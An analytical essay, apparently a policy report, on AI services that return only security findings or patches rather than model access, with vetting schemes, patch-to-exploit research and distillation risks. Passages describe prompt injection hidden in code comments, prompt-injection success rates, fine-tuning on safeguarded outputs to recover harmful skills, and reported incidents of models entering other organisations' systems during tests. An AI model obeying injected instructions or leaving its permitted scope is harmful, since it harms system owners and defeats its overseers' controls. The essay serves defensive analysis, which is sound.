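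Other results from the same experiment support the objection. About 70% of the people who got a letter never called, and they appeared needier than those who did. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's estimates suggest that people underestimate what they would gain by applying, and that needier people underestimate it more. Lowering these hurdles brought in less needy people, but something else still kept out many of the neediest.

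Such low enrolment is hard to explain as a sensible response to the time and expense of applying. New enrollees received about $1,300 a year on average. In a survey from the late 1990s, applying took about five hours and $10, and the process has probably become easier since. Forgetfulness seems to have been part of the reason. A reminder postcard costing about 35 cents raised enrolment in the letter group from 9% to 11%.

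Owners of software could make the same mistake, because they decide whether to sign up based on what they think a patch is worth, not its actual worth. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may never have heard of the service, or may guess that it is worth 8 to her when it is really worth 80. If signing up takes an effort of 10, she stays away. A professional attacker who follows security news closely is less likely to misjudge what he could gain. A hurdle that looks effective in the table could therefore exclude understaffed owners and admit well-informed attackers.

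Making food benefits easier to claim leaves less money for the neediest if it attracts people who need the benefits less. An AI provider has an advantage here, because owners who gain only a little from a patch add some computing costs but make nobody less safe. The provider can therefore make claiming as easy as possible for honest users, provided that attackers still don't find it worthwhile. In the example without the leak, an effort of 6 would deter the attacker as well as an effort of 10, and would leave the owner with 74.

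### Rice and vouchers in Indonesia

The way a programme delivers help can matter more than the form of the help. The Indonesian government began replacing the rice it gave poor households with electronic vouchers of about the same value, which households could spend on rice and eggs. It made the change across 105 districts in random order, which let Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues compare the two forms of aid in *Electronic Food Vouchers* (2023).

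The households that the government meant to help received 46% more assistance in districts with vouchers than in those with rice, and poverty among the poorest 15% of households fell by 20%. In theory, the rice should have been better at deterring richer households. Finkelstein (2024), in the lecture slides *Redistribution*, points out that the vouchers were more flexible and could buy better food, both of which might appeal more to the better-off.

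The explanation is mostly administrative. Local agents had been sharing the rice among many more households than the government intended, including ineligible ones, and an electronic voucher is harder to divide than a sack of rice. Gadenne and Singhal report that total aid was the same under both systems. Some poor households got nothing under the vouchers, but the vouchers did much more to keep aid from ineligible households, and poorer households received more overall.

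In the patch example, the attacker stays away because a patch for the owner's code is almost useless to him. That reasoning doesn't cover an employee or reseller who collects patches on the owner's behalf and passes them on, which is a reason not to rely on the form of help alone. A provider might get more protection from making sure each result reaches the right organisation than from making the results slightly narrower.

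### Self-targeting and identity checks

A provider can also try to find out who its users are. Finkelstein's slides distinguish self-targeting from tagging, in which a government uses a visible characteristic such as age or disability to decide who gets help. Some AI developers use a form of tagging when they check a security team's credentials before giving it wider access to a model.

For an identity check, the provider needs information about each applicant that predicts well what the applicant will do. A clean record may not be enough, since a registered company that has one can still employ a thief. For self-targeting, the provider needs a rough idea of how much honest users and attackers value the result and what they must give up to claim it, but no information about particular applicants. Attackers won't reveal this, and it can change when someone finds a new way to use a patch.

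Identity checks exclude honest users who can't prove who they are, such as independent researchers, volunteers or organisations in countries whose records the provider can't verify. Gadenne and Singhal report that when India's food programme introduced biometric identity checks, more of the most vulnerable households wrongly lost access because they were less able to use the new technology.

Self-targeting wrongly excludes honest people who want the same things as attackers. For example, companies pay penetration testers to find weaknesses by breaking into their systems. A tester may need a working exploit and have little use for a patch. If she values the patch at 5, she stays away, as the attacker does. No change in the amount of effort would bring her in without also bringing him in. They differ in whether they have permission, which a provider can find out only by checking.

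Welfare programmes usually combine the two methods. VoxEU's *Why In-Kind Benefits?* says it is difficult to find a large programme that relies purely on self-targeting. Many programmes have features that encourage the right people to apply, but governments still spend a lot on checking eligibility.

Checking identity and limiting help to a patch can together deter an attacker even when neither is enough alone. Suppose applying takes an attacker effort worth 10, and an identity check catches four attackers out of five but carries no further penalty. Direct access is worth 100 to him, so a one-in-five chance of getting it is worth 20, and he applies because he expects to gain 10. Without the check, he also applies for the patch that reveals too much, because it is worth 25 to him and he gains 15. But if the provider offers only that patch and also checks identity, his chance of getting it is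 worth 5, which is less than the effort of applying. An honest owner who passes the check 19 times out of 20 still expects to gain 66.

This works only if passing the check once doesn't give the attacker a long series of patches. If passing once gave him ten patches worth 25 each, a one-in-five chance of passing would be worth 50 to him, and he would apply again unless each request took some effort. The check also leaves one honest owner in 20 with nothing.

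The provider can reduce such exclusions by offering patches without an identity check and requiring one only for direct access. A volunteer with no credentials could then get her code fixed, and a penetration tester could prove who she is and use the model itself. The only honest users still excluded would be those who need direct access but cannot prove who they are. However, attackers could also request patches without a check, so this arrangement is suitable only if the patches reveal little that attackers can use.

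## How AI services that return only results are built

Anthropic's services came close to this arrangement in the second half of 2026. Companies can have Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest class of model, scan their code without being able to instruct it. People who want to instruct it themselves must first verify their identity. OpenAI sells similar services but relies more on vetting. Either company can restrict both what users ask and what they get back, but a service that tightly restricts requests can still return detailed results.

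### A scan by Claude Mythos

On 21 August 2026, Anthropic began letting customers on its Enterprise plan run Claude Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that looks for security flaws in source code and suggests fixes. Until then, Anthropic had limited the Mythos models to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. The models are very good at attacking software as well as defending it. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test in which an early version of Mythos made five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. It turned a known crash into a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials.

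Anthropic offers the scan more widely than the model because it considers direct access the riskiest form of help. The company is applying the same reasoning to security products that its partners sell. In these products, Mythos runs in the background on a defined task, and the customer sees only the intended output, such as a list of suggested patches.

A Claude Security customer starts by connecting up to eight repositories, where programmers store a project's code. The terms in Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* permit scans only of code that the customer or its company owns and has the rights to scan. This excludes open-source projects that are not part of the company's own software. The rule is important because a list of flaws helps owners repair their software but could also help other people attack it.

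But Anthropic mostly relies on customers' promise to follow the rule. To connect a repository, the customer grants Claude access to it on the code-hosting site GitHub or, if it is hosted elsewhere, supplies a token (a kind of password) that can read it. Either step shows that the customer can read the code, but not that the company owns it. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude Security with zero data retention and may keep data to deal with breaches of its usage policy, so it might later catch a customer who breaks the rule.

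The model reads the code and writes a threat model, an account of who might attack the software and how. It then traces how data moves between files and repositories, looks for flaws, and critically reviews its findings before reporting them. Later it runs smaller scans as programmers change the code. Two scans of the same code can give different results because the model chooses its route through the code each time.

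In August, Anthropic described a finding as consisting of a category of flaw, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. The current version, which fully replaced the earlier one on 23 November 2026, gives the customer much more detail. Each finding includes the files and line numbers, an explanation of the flaw (sometimes with a diagram of the attack path), and repair guidance. One field covers how an attacker would reach and exploit the flaw, and another covers the exploit scenario, the conditions it needs and the damage it would do.

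This is far more than the bare patch in the earlier examples, and it would give a competent programmer a good start on an exploit. The finding is fairly safe to hand over because it concerns the customer's own code, so the ownership rule matters more than the absence of a box for typing instructions. Findings can also spread beyond the people with access to the code, because some colleagues can read them for repositories they can't open on GitHub, and users can export them to other tools.

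The last step is writing the patch, which Mythos doesn't have to do. When a user chooses to fix a finding, it opens in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a model the organisation can already use writes the change. A person must review and approve every patch before it goes into the software. Because that person works for the customer, the review protects the customer from bad patches but doesn't stop the customer from harming outsiders.

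This division of labour is also why the scan gives no wider access to Mythos. Claude Code and the chat window attached to each project run on models the organisation already has, so a customer who asks either of them for an exploit gets whatever those models would have given anyway, with their usual safeguards.

Customers can still influence the scan by editing the threat model, uploading documents about their systems and writing the code itself. Someone could hide an instruction in a code comment, a trick known as prompt injection, and hope that the answer comes back in one of a finding's text fields. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to check that the model stays within its task in partners' products, but its announcement includes no figure for how often the model strays.

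### Vetted users and their customers

People who want to instruct the model for security work can apply to Anthropic's vetting scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Since 6 October 2026, the program has had three tiers, each covering Mythos and the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
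|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The checks get much stricter from one tier to the next. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and supply evidence of its work, such as testers' certifications or a redacted test report. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, denial-of-service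 attacks and mass destruction of data. It also retains users' data by default to watch for misuse.

Any such scheme is vulnerable to stolen credentials, because a thief gains access without being vetted. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and stop accepting long-lived access keys.

The new tiers have made the result-only scan less of a restriction than it was in August. An independent researcher with a passport can now apply for direct access to Mythos and expect an answer within days. By the test from food aid, withholding the model in Claude Security now affects only people who can't or won't pass the identity check, or who want something that Defense Access still blocks, such as writing exploits. That group may well include most attackers, because criminals have good reason not to identify themselves to a company that keeps their requests.

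Approval covers only an organisation's own security work, plus independent bug-hunting within the programme's rules. A security firm that wants to use the model for its customers needs separate approval for each thing it sells, and Anthropic distinguishes three cases:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
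- In a constrained product, customers use software that the firm has built for defensive work, again without directing the model or seeing its raw output.
- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a tool in which customers can prompt the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. These rules directly apply the idea of a result-only service. A vetted firm may sell a hospital the model's work but may not let the hospital instruct the model under the firm's permissions.

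Anthropic accepts constrained products only with Defense Access and data retention, and it states no such conditions for managed services. It doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a person reviews the results of a managed service. A tester who reads each report before it goes out can notice that a customer keeps asking about somebody else's network, whereas a product performs the same task for whoever logs in. However, a managed service can grow only as fast as the firm can hire reviewers.

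### OpenAI's services

OpenAI's Codex Security produces results similar to Claude Security's. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the service builds a threat model specific to the code, explores realistic attacks, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes patches for a person to review. Each finding links the faulty code to the point where an attacker could get in and gives the likelihood, the impact and any evidence against the finding. OpenAI advises users to accept a finding before generating and reviewing a single patch for it.

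The user's position is different, though, because Codex Security also comes as a plugin for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and anyone who runs it there is already instructing a model. So we can't tell whether a service is result-only from the format of its output, since two customers could receive nearly identical reports when only one of them can question the model that produced theirs.

OpenAI focuses more on deciding who may use which model. Its Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for security work, such as GPT‑5.6‑Cyber.

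OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often each model carries out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or developing a chain of exploits. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests because GPT‑5.6 Sol's training already led it to refuse nearly all of them. Daybreak Blue is mainly useful for milder work such as malware analysis.

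GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed many more requests than Sol, but it did not do better on every test. It was better at turning known flaws into exploits in one benchmark, but worse at a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. OpenAI built GPT‑5.6‑Cyber from Sol, so Sol probably already had much of the skill needed to complete the additional requests, but its safeguards led it to refuse them.

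An exchange that OpenAI published in May 2026 shows how vetting users affects a model's responses. A user asked for a working exploit, with documentation, for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The standard GPT‑5.5 refused. The same model wrote the exploit for a vetted defender but declined to try it on a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the most permissive version, also prepared an attack on the live site and tested it on a local copy.

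OpenAI's rule on customers is similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI tells Daybreak users not to enable it for customer-facing applications or for third parties, but approved partners may offer managed services or build the model into products with what OpenAI calls "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports that access to the underlying model stays with the partner.

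OpenAI has since mostly widened vetted access. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). In the aid comparison, most of this is closer to earmarked money than to goods in kind. In November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model it trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits the researcher sets.

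### Narrow tools and attack testing

*Asymmetry by Design* proposed versions of several of these arrangements in 2025. It starts from the premise that developers tend to decide who gets access to a capability by considering how attackers might use it, without asking which defenders could use it safely. It recommends giving fewer people direct access to riskier capabilities, while ensuring that defenders get some benefit from even the most tightly restricted ones.

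A security company's staff don't need a model with skill in biology, and a dishonest employee might abuse one. The paper gives this as one reason to offer a narrow "cyber-tool" instead of a general model.

The proposal for attack testing as a service is closer to a true result-only service. The owner of a very capable AI system, perhaps a government, would use it to imitate an attack by a leading state and then report the findings to defenders. Such an exercise can take human teams weeks or months, and few people have the skill. Automation could make it available to many more organisations. Without such a service, the paper argues, tight restrictions would leave defenders exposed to states that build equally capable systems.

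The scheme requires trust in both directions. A power company would have to let the system into its most sensitive networks. If an intelligence agency ran the test, the company might fear that the agency would keep the flaws for its own use, or that regulators would hold the company liable for them. The system's owner might not want to reveal its methods of attack, and might hand over only redacted lessons, which could be of limited use. For example, a company told only that the attack reached its control room would still have to find the flaw that let it in. The price could also be too high for the organisations that most need the test.

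*Asymmetry by Design* also notes that an owner who discovers a new type of exploit can choose how much to reveal. The owner could discreetly warn those whose systems are affected, or share a demonstration, working code or the full research method. The amount of information in a "result" can therefore vary widely. A Claude Security finding contains more than a warning but less than working code.

### Narrowing the model itself

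A provider can also try to narrow the model, so that even someone who instructs it gets only one kind of help. The provider can do this at different stages, from choosing the training data to controlling how answers are worded.

With data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) finds that this seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Training sets are so large that developers can't be sure they have removed everything dangerous. Filtering is also poorly suited to software security, because attack and defence use the same skills.

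Unlearning starts from a finished model and disrupts the internal patterns that represent a dangerous subject. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid the unlearning. This is a serious weakness in a downloadable model, which anyone can retrain, but it matters less when the model runs on the provider's servers and users cannot retrain it.

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one on chosen tasks, such as repairing faulty code. Because the small model is trained only on those tasks, it should have fewer other skills to misuse. *Asymmetry by Design* describes distillation and unlearning as more promising than refusals or filters, which users can get around with carefully worded prompts. But it says researchers have yet to show that a model narrowed in this way stays useful enough.

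The easiest method is to tell the model to stay on topic. The operator starts every conversation with a standing instruction, such as to answer only questions about a bank's products. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models follow such instructions, gave 20 downloadable models narrow roles and asked them questions inside and outside those roles. The best model scored about 80% on a measure that combines answering questions within the role and refusing those outside it, and the Llama 3 models scored about 24%. Adding a reminder to the prompt improved the scores considerably. These results show that a standing instruction was a weak barrier in 2025, though the tested models are more than a year old and current ones probably do better.

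In 2025, OpenAI introduced a different approach called safe-completions, which limits the detail in an answer instead of refusing the whole request. The model learns to judge whether its answer would be dangerous, and to help as far as it safely can. In the React example, the standard GPT‑5.5 could decline to write the exploit but offer a program that checks for vulnerable versions, rules for detecting attacks in server logs, and a write-up without the exploit details. This suits dual-use requests because the provider doesn't have to guess whether the user is honest. A patient user may still be able to collect the missing details by asking a series of innocent-looking questions.

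Determined attackers make all limits on a model's behaviour less reliable. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures for prompt injection against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The success rate had been falling, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be roughly 6.7%, and an attacker with fifty attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent and newer models are probably harder to fool, but a low failure rate per request still isn't enough against someone who can keep trying. OpenAI's more recent figure of 1.5% for GPT‑5.6 Sol is more encouraging, but it measures how often the model complied with a set of requests, which is an easier test than facing an attacker who rewords each request until it works.

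A result-only service helps here because it makes attempts slow and expensive, so an attacker gets fewer of them, though the model may be just as easy to fool each time. Someone chatting with a model can try fifty wordings in an afternoon, while someone hiding instructions in code for Claude Security to scan may have to wait hours for the first scan, pay for it, and leave a record under a company's account.

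Providers also have to keep the model within bounds, even when the user is honest. UC Today mentions recent incidents at major AI companies in which models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Providers can train a model to stay within its scope, as OpenAI did with GPT‑6 Cyber, or run it on a machine that can't reach anything else. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, argues that the controls that matter are in the surrounding infrastructure. That seems right for result-only services too, because a provider can check whether a machine has an internet connection or whether a report contains only the permitted fields without relying on the model's judgment.

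### Delivering results to open-source projects

Open-source projects often receive an AI model's work without any access to the model. In Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts check the model's findings and test patches before the maintainers see them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 858 issues across 41 projects and 263 resulting patches, 143 of which maintainers had accepted. Anthropic scans open-source software itself and sends maintainers reports that people have reviewed. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 that the projects had fixed, or about 12%. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's count patches and Anthropic's count reported flaws, some of them probably very recent. In both programs, users are protected only after maintainers find time to act on what they receive.

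The curl project was already short of time. Its program for transferring data has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the project was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Most were detailed and high-quality, and he was spending almost all his working time on them.

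Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to Mythos earlier that spring and signed a contract, but the access never came. Instead, someone who already had the model offered to scan curl and send him the report. He was happy with this, since he wouldn't have had much time to experiment with prompts anyway. The report arrived on 6 May 2026, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms among them.

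The one real vulnerability found in curl is a poor guide to what such a scan would find elsewhere, because curl is among the most heavily tested programs in the world. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but said it might do better on other code. The report's overconfidence has a parallel in a set of 27 findings described by Help Net Security. Mythos misjudged the severity of 14 of them, overstating it in 13. Recipients of finished results therefore need enough expertise to check them. Curl's team had that expertise, but a small hospital given the same five "confirmed" vulnerabilities might have spent its whole repair budget on the wrong ones.

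The restriction barely limited Stenberg, because a single thorough scan was roughly what he would have asked for anyway. He did give up the chance to try again with different prompts, which he expects will help researchers find more flaws. The case can't show how much misuse the restriction prevented, since nobody doubted his intentions. The report was still sensitive because it described an unpatched flaw in software running on billions of devices, so Stenberg kept the details private until the next release of curl, planned for late June.

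## What a recipient can recover from a finished result

A patch can reveal a flaw, much as the report on curl could have. Someone who compares the old and new code can see from the changed lines where the flaw was, and may be able to attack machines that still run the old version.

Other kinds of result also carry some information about the skill that produced them. A recipient can analyse a result, study many of them as worked examples, or use a large number to train another AI model. Each of these narrows the difference between a result-only service and direct access. But a single patch may reveal the flaw it fixes, whereas training a model usually takes thousands of results.

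### Working back from a patch to the flaw

Attackers were already studying patches by hand in 2008, when *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues) showed that software could do part of the work. Given the old and patched versions of each of five Microsoft programs, the software produced an input that triggered the flaw in the old version, usually within a few minutes. The paper concluded that defenders should assume that anyone who has a patch also has an exploit.

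Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called Brumley and colleagues' claim overstated, because turning a patch into a working attack takes many steps and their software automated only one of them, in certain cases. Brumley and colleagues also defined an exploit broadly, as any input that makes the program behave unsafely, even if it only crashes. The objection seems fair for 2008, when an attacker would still have needed an expert to complete the attack.

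AI models can now do much more of that job. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested several of Anthropic's Claude models on recent patches for Windows and for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. For Windows, the models had only what an attacker would have had on the day Microsoft released the patches. The strongest was Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. SecurityWeek reported the time for its eight Windows exploits.

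| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time until it first triggered one | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Full exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Time until it had all eight | About 12 hours | Within 18 hours |
| Full exploits by the next-best model | 2 | 0 |

Mythos took 31 minutes to make Windows crash, which shows that it had found the flaw but doesn't give an attacker control of the machine. The full exploits took longer and cost about $2,000 each in computing charges. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* incorrectly gives 31 minutes as the time Mythos needed to write a Windows exploit.

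The test also left out some of the work of a real attack. The Windows flaws help only someone who already has a limited account on the machine and wants full control of it. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. A real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts, and Microsoft appears to assume in its forecasts that it still does. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of them.

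The results also suggest that what an attacker can learn from a patch depends on the model used to analyze it. All the models received the same Windows patches, but only Mythos Preview turned any of them into a full exploit. A provider that releases patches and withholds its strongest model therefore gives attackers information about the flaws but not the best tool for exploiting them.

This advantage may not last, since attackers can do a lot with weaker models. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, describes an attack on a widely used print-management program. One person directed a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap downloadable model, to exploit two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. In November 2026, *Google Finds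 AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that Google had discovered an AI framework designed to turn patches into exploits, as Brumley and colleagues had warned.

### How long machines stay unpatched

A patch helps attackers only while somebody still runs the old version, but organisations often keep running it for weeks. CyberScoop reports Verizon's figures on how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

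Delays like these used to be less dangerous because attackers were slow too. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, which found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

Some recent attacks have come much sooner. *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation*, by the security firm ELLIO, describes attacks on a flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The first probes arrived the morning after WordPress released the fix, and mass exploitation began about 16 hours later. ELLIO infers from this speed that the attackers had studied the patch. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after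 a flaw became public. Either attack would have succeeded against an organisation that took the median 43 days to patch, though the speed doesn't prove that the attackers used AI.

AI services may also increase the number of patches waiting for installation. If an organisation receives ten patches a month and takes a month and a half to install each one, about 15 are waiting at any time. If AI doubles the number of patches and installation gets no faster, about 30 are waiting, and each gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes. Microsoft (2026) already tells customers to expect faster discovery of flaws to affect the size of its monthly releases. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 of the listed flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024.

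Flaws are still worth patching even though a patch can guide attackers to them, because attackers with capable models can find many flaws without that help. But the value of a patching service depends partly on how fast its users can install the patches.

### Getting patches installed before attackers can use them

A result-only service can avoid much of the problem by delivering patches privately. If the hospital wrote its own records software and runs the only copy, nobody outside the hospital needs to see the patch. Once staff have installed it, no unpatched copy is left to attack. The information revealed by the patch, which was worth 20 to an attacker in the earlier example, would then be worth almost nothing.

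Private delivery doesn't work for software that many people run, because the seller has to send the fix to all its customers, and an attacker can be one of them. Open-source projects have a further problem because they often publish a fix in their public code before they release a new version to users. The median gap was 19 days for the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. In one case, Mythos Preview took less than an hour to write an exploit for a flaw whose fix would not reach users for another 18 days.

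Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is ready can also fail. Ezra and Zhang report that details of two flaws in PHP, a language that most websites use, leaked before the patch was available. Decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded attempts to exploit the flaws 12 hours before the patch came out.

With a coordinated release, everyone gets the fix at about the same time. Brumley and colleagues suggested encrypting the patch before sending it out, so that nobody could read or install it, and later broadcasting a short key that unlocks it for everyone at once. A computer that is switched off when the key is broadcast would still be left unpatched. The scheme also makes people wait to use a fix they already have, which is hard to justify if some attackers know about the flaw.

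They also considered hiding the real change in a patch among many irrelevant ones, but warned that better analysis tools might still find it and that the extra changes could slow the software down. Disguise would probably gain even less time now, since Mythos Preview succeeded with Windows code that lacked the names and structure programmers normally rely on. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has done something simpler and now releases its small updates about once a week instead of once a month.

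Automatic installation reduces users' delay in applying updates. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026) reports that Microsoft now advises organisations to put off security updates for less than three days. Microsoft's reason, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft Urges Faster Windows Update Deployment As AI Accelerates Cyberattacks*, is that a delay of a couple of weeks gives attackers with AI "ample time". For the flaw that ELLIO describes, WordPress forced automatic updates on sites that supported them.

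Installing patches faster can greatly reduce the total time that computers stay vulnerable. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates, typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and 900 install a patch at an even pace over seven days while the rest install it on day 11. If an exploit appears after 18 hours, about 900 computers are still vulnerable, and their remaining exposure adds up to about 3,500 computer-days. If all 1,000 install the patch at an even pace over three days, the total is only about 840. But 750 computers are still vulnerable when the exploit appears, so an attacker who strikes everywhere at once would do nearly as much damage as under the slower schedule.

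Some equipment can't follow such a schedule. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the manufacturer for updates. The hospital might patch its records system in a day but have to leave a scanner unpatched for months. In an interview for Coker's (2026) *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, Dick O'Brien of Symantec argues that organisations should assume attackers will exploit their flaws and not rely on patching alone. Microsoft similarly recommends dividing networks into separate parts, which would make it harder for someone who breaks into the scanner to reach the patient records.

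### Training another model on the results

A single patch reveals little about how to find flaws in general, but someone with a large collection of outputs can train another model on them to do similar work. This technique, called distillation, lets outsiders copy some of a model's abilities without its developer's permission.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies believe that the companies have extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models'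 secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes, but object to its use to extract restricted capabilities.

Large-scale copying can be hard to spot from any one account. Lawfare reports that, according to Anthropic, Chinese labs generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach in a few months. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts.

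The copies are usually worse than the original, as Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, noted in an April 2026 memorandum described in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He added that the copiers can remove the original model's safeguards, so a worse copy may still be more useful to a criminal than a better model with its safeguards intact.

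Filtering out harmful answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because a recipient can train an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless-looking answers. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this training closed about 40% of the gap between open models and an unrestricted leading model on harmful tasks. For example, if an open model scored 20 and the leading model 70, closing 40% of the gap would raise the open model's score to 40. Training on answers from less closely related subjects helped much less.

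The importance of related subjects is a problem for software security, where attack and defence overlap so much. A model trained on enough pairs of faulty and repaired code might therefore become better at attack as well as defence. I know of no study that measures how large this effect is.

A service that supplies only results at least gives someone trying to copy the model much less material. Patch the Planet had produced 263 patches at OpenAI's last count, while the 16 million exchanges with Claude are about 60,000 times that number. A patch alone also lacks the explanations and intermediate steps that would probably make each example more useful for training.

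But a commercial service with thousands of customers will produce far more than 263 patches, and a copier could submit large amounts of its own code to collect them. The provider therefore needs to limit how many patches one customer can collect, including through linked accounts. Anthropic has tried another defence for direct access to Fable 5. Axios reports that certain distillation requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, so a copier learns only from that model's answers.

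People can also combine harmless results without training a model, so a provider that checks each result separately could approve every one and still contribute to something it would have refused to produce. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that a weak model did better at harmful tasks with harmless help from a stronger one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) offers a way to test safeguards against users who hide their purpose.

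### What people learn from finished work

People can also learn from the results they receive, but they seem to learn less when someone else does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete answer, and the other half had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

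The programmers who had used AI did worse on the quiz, averaging 50% against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but either gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although everyone in it completed both tasks and four people in the other group did not.

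How people used the assistant may have mattered more than whether they had it. Four programmers only asked it to write code and pasted in the answers. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65%.

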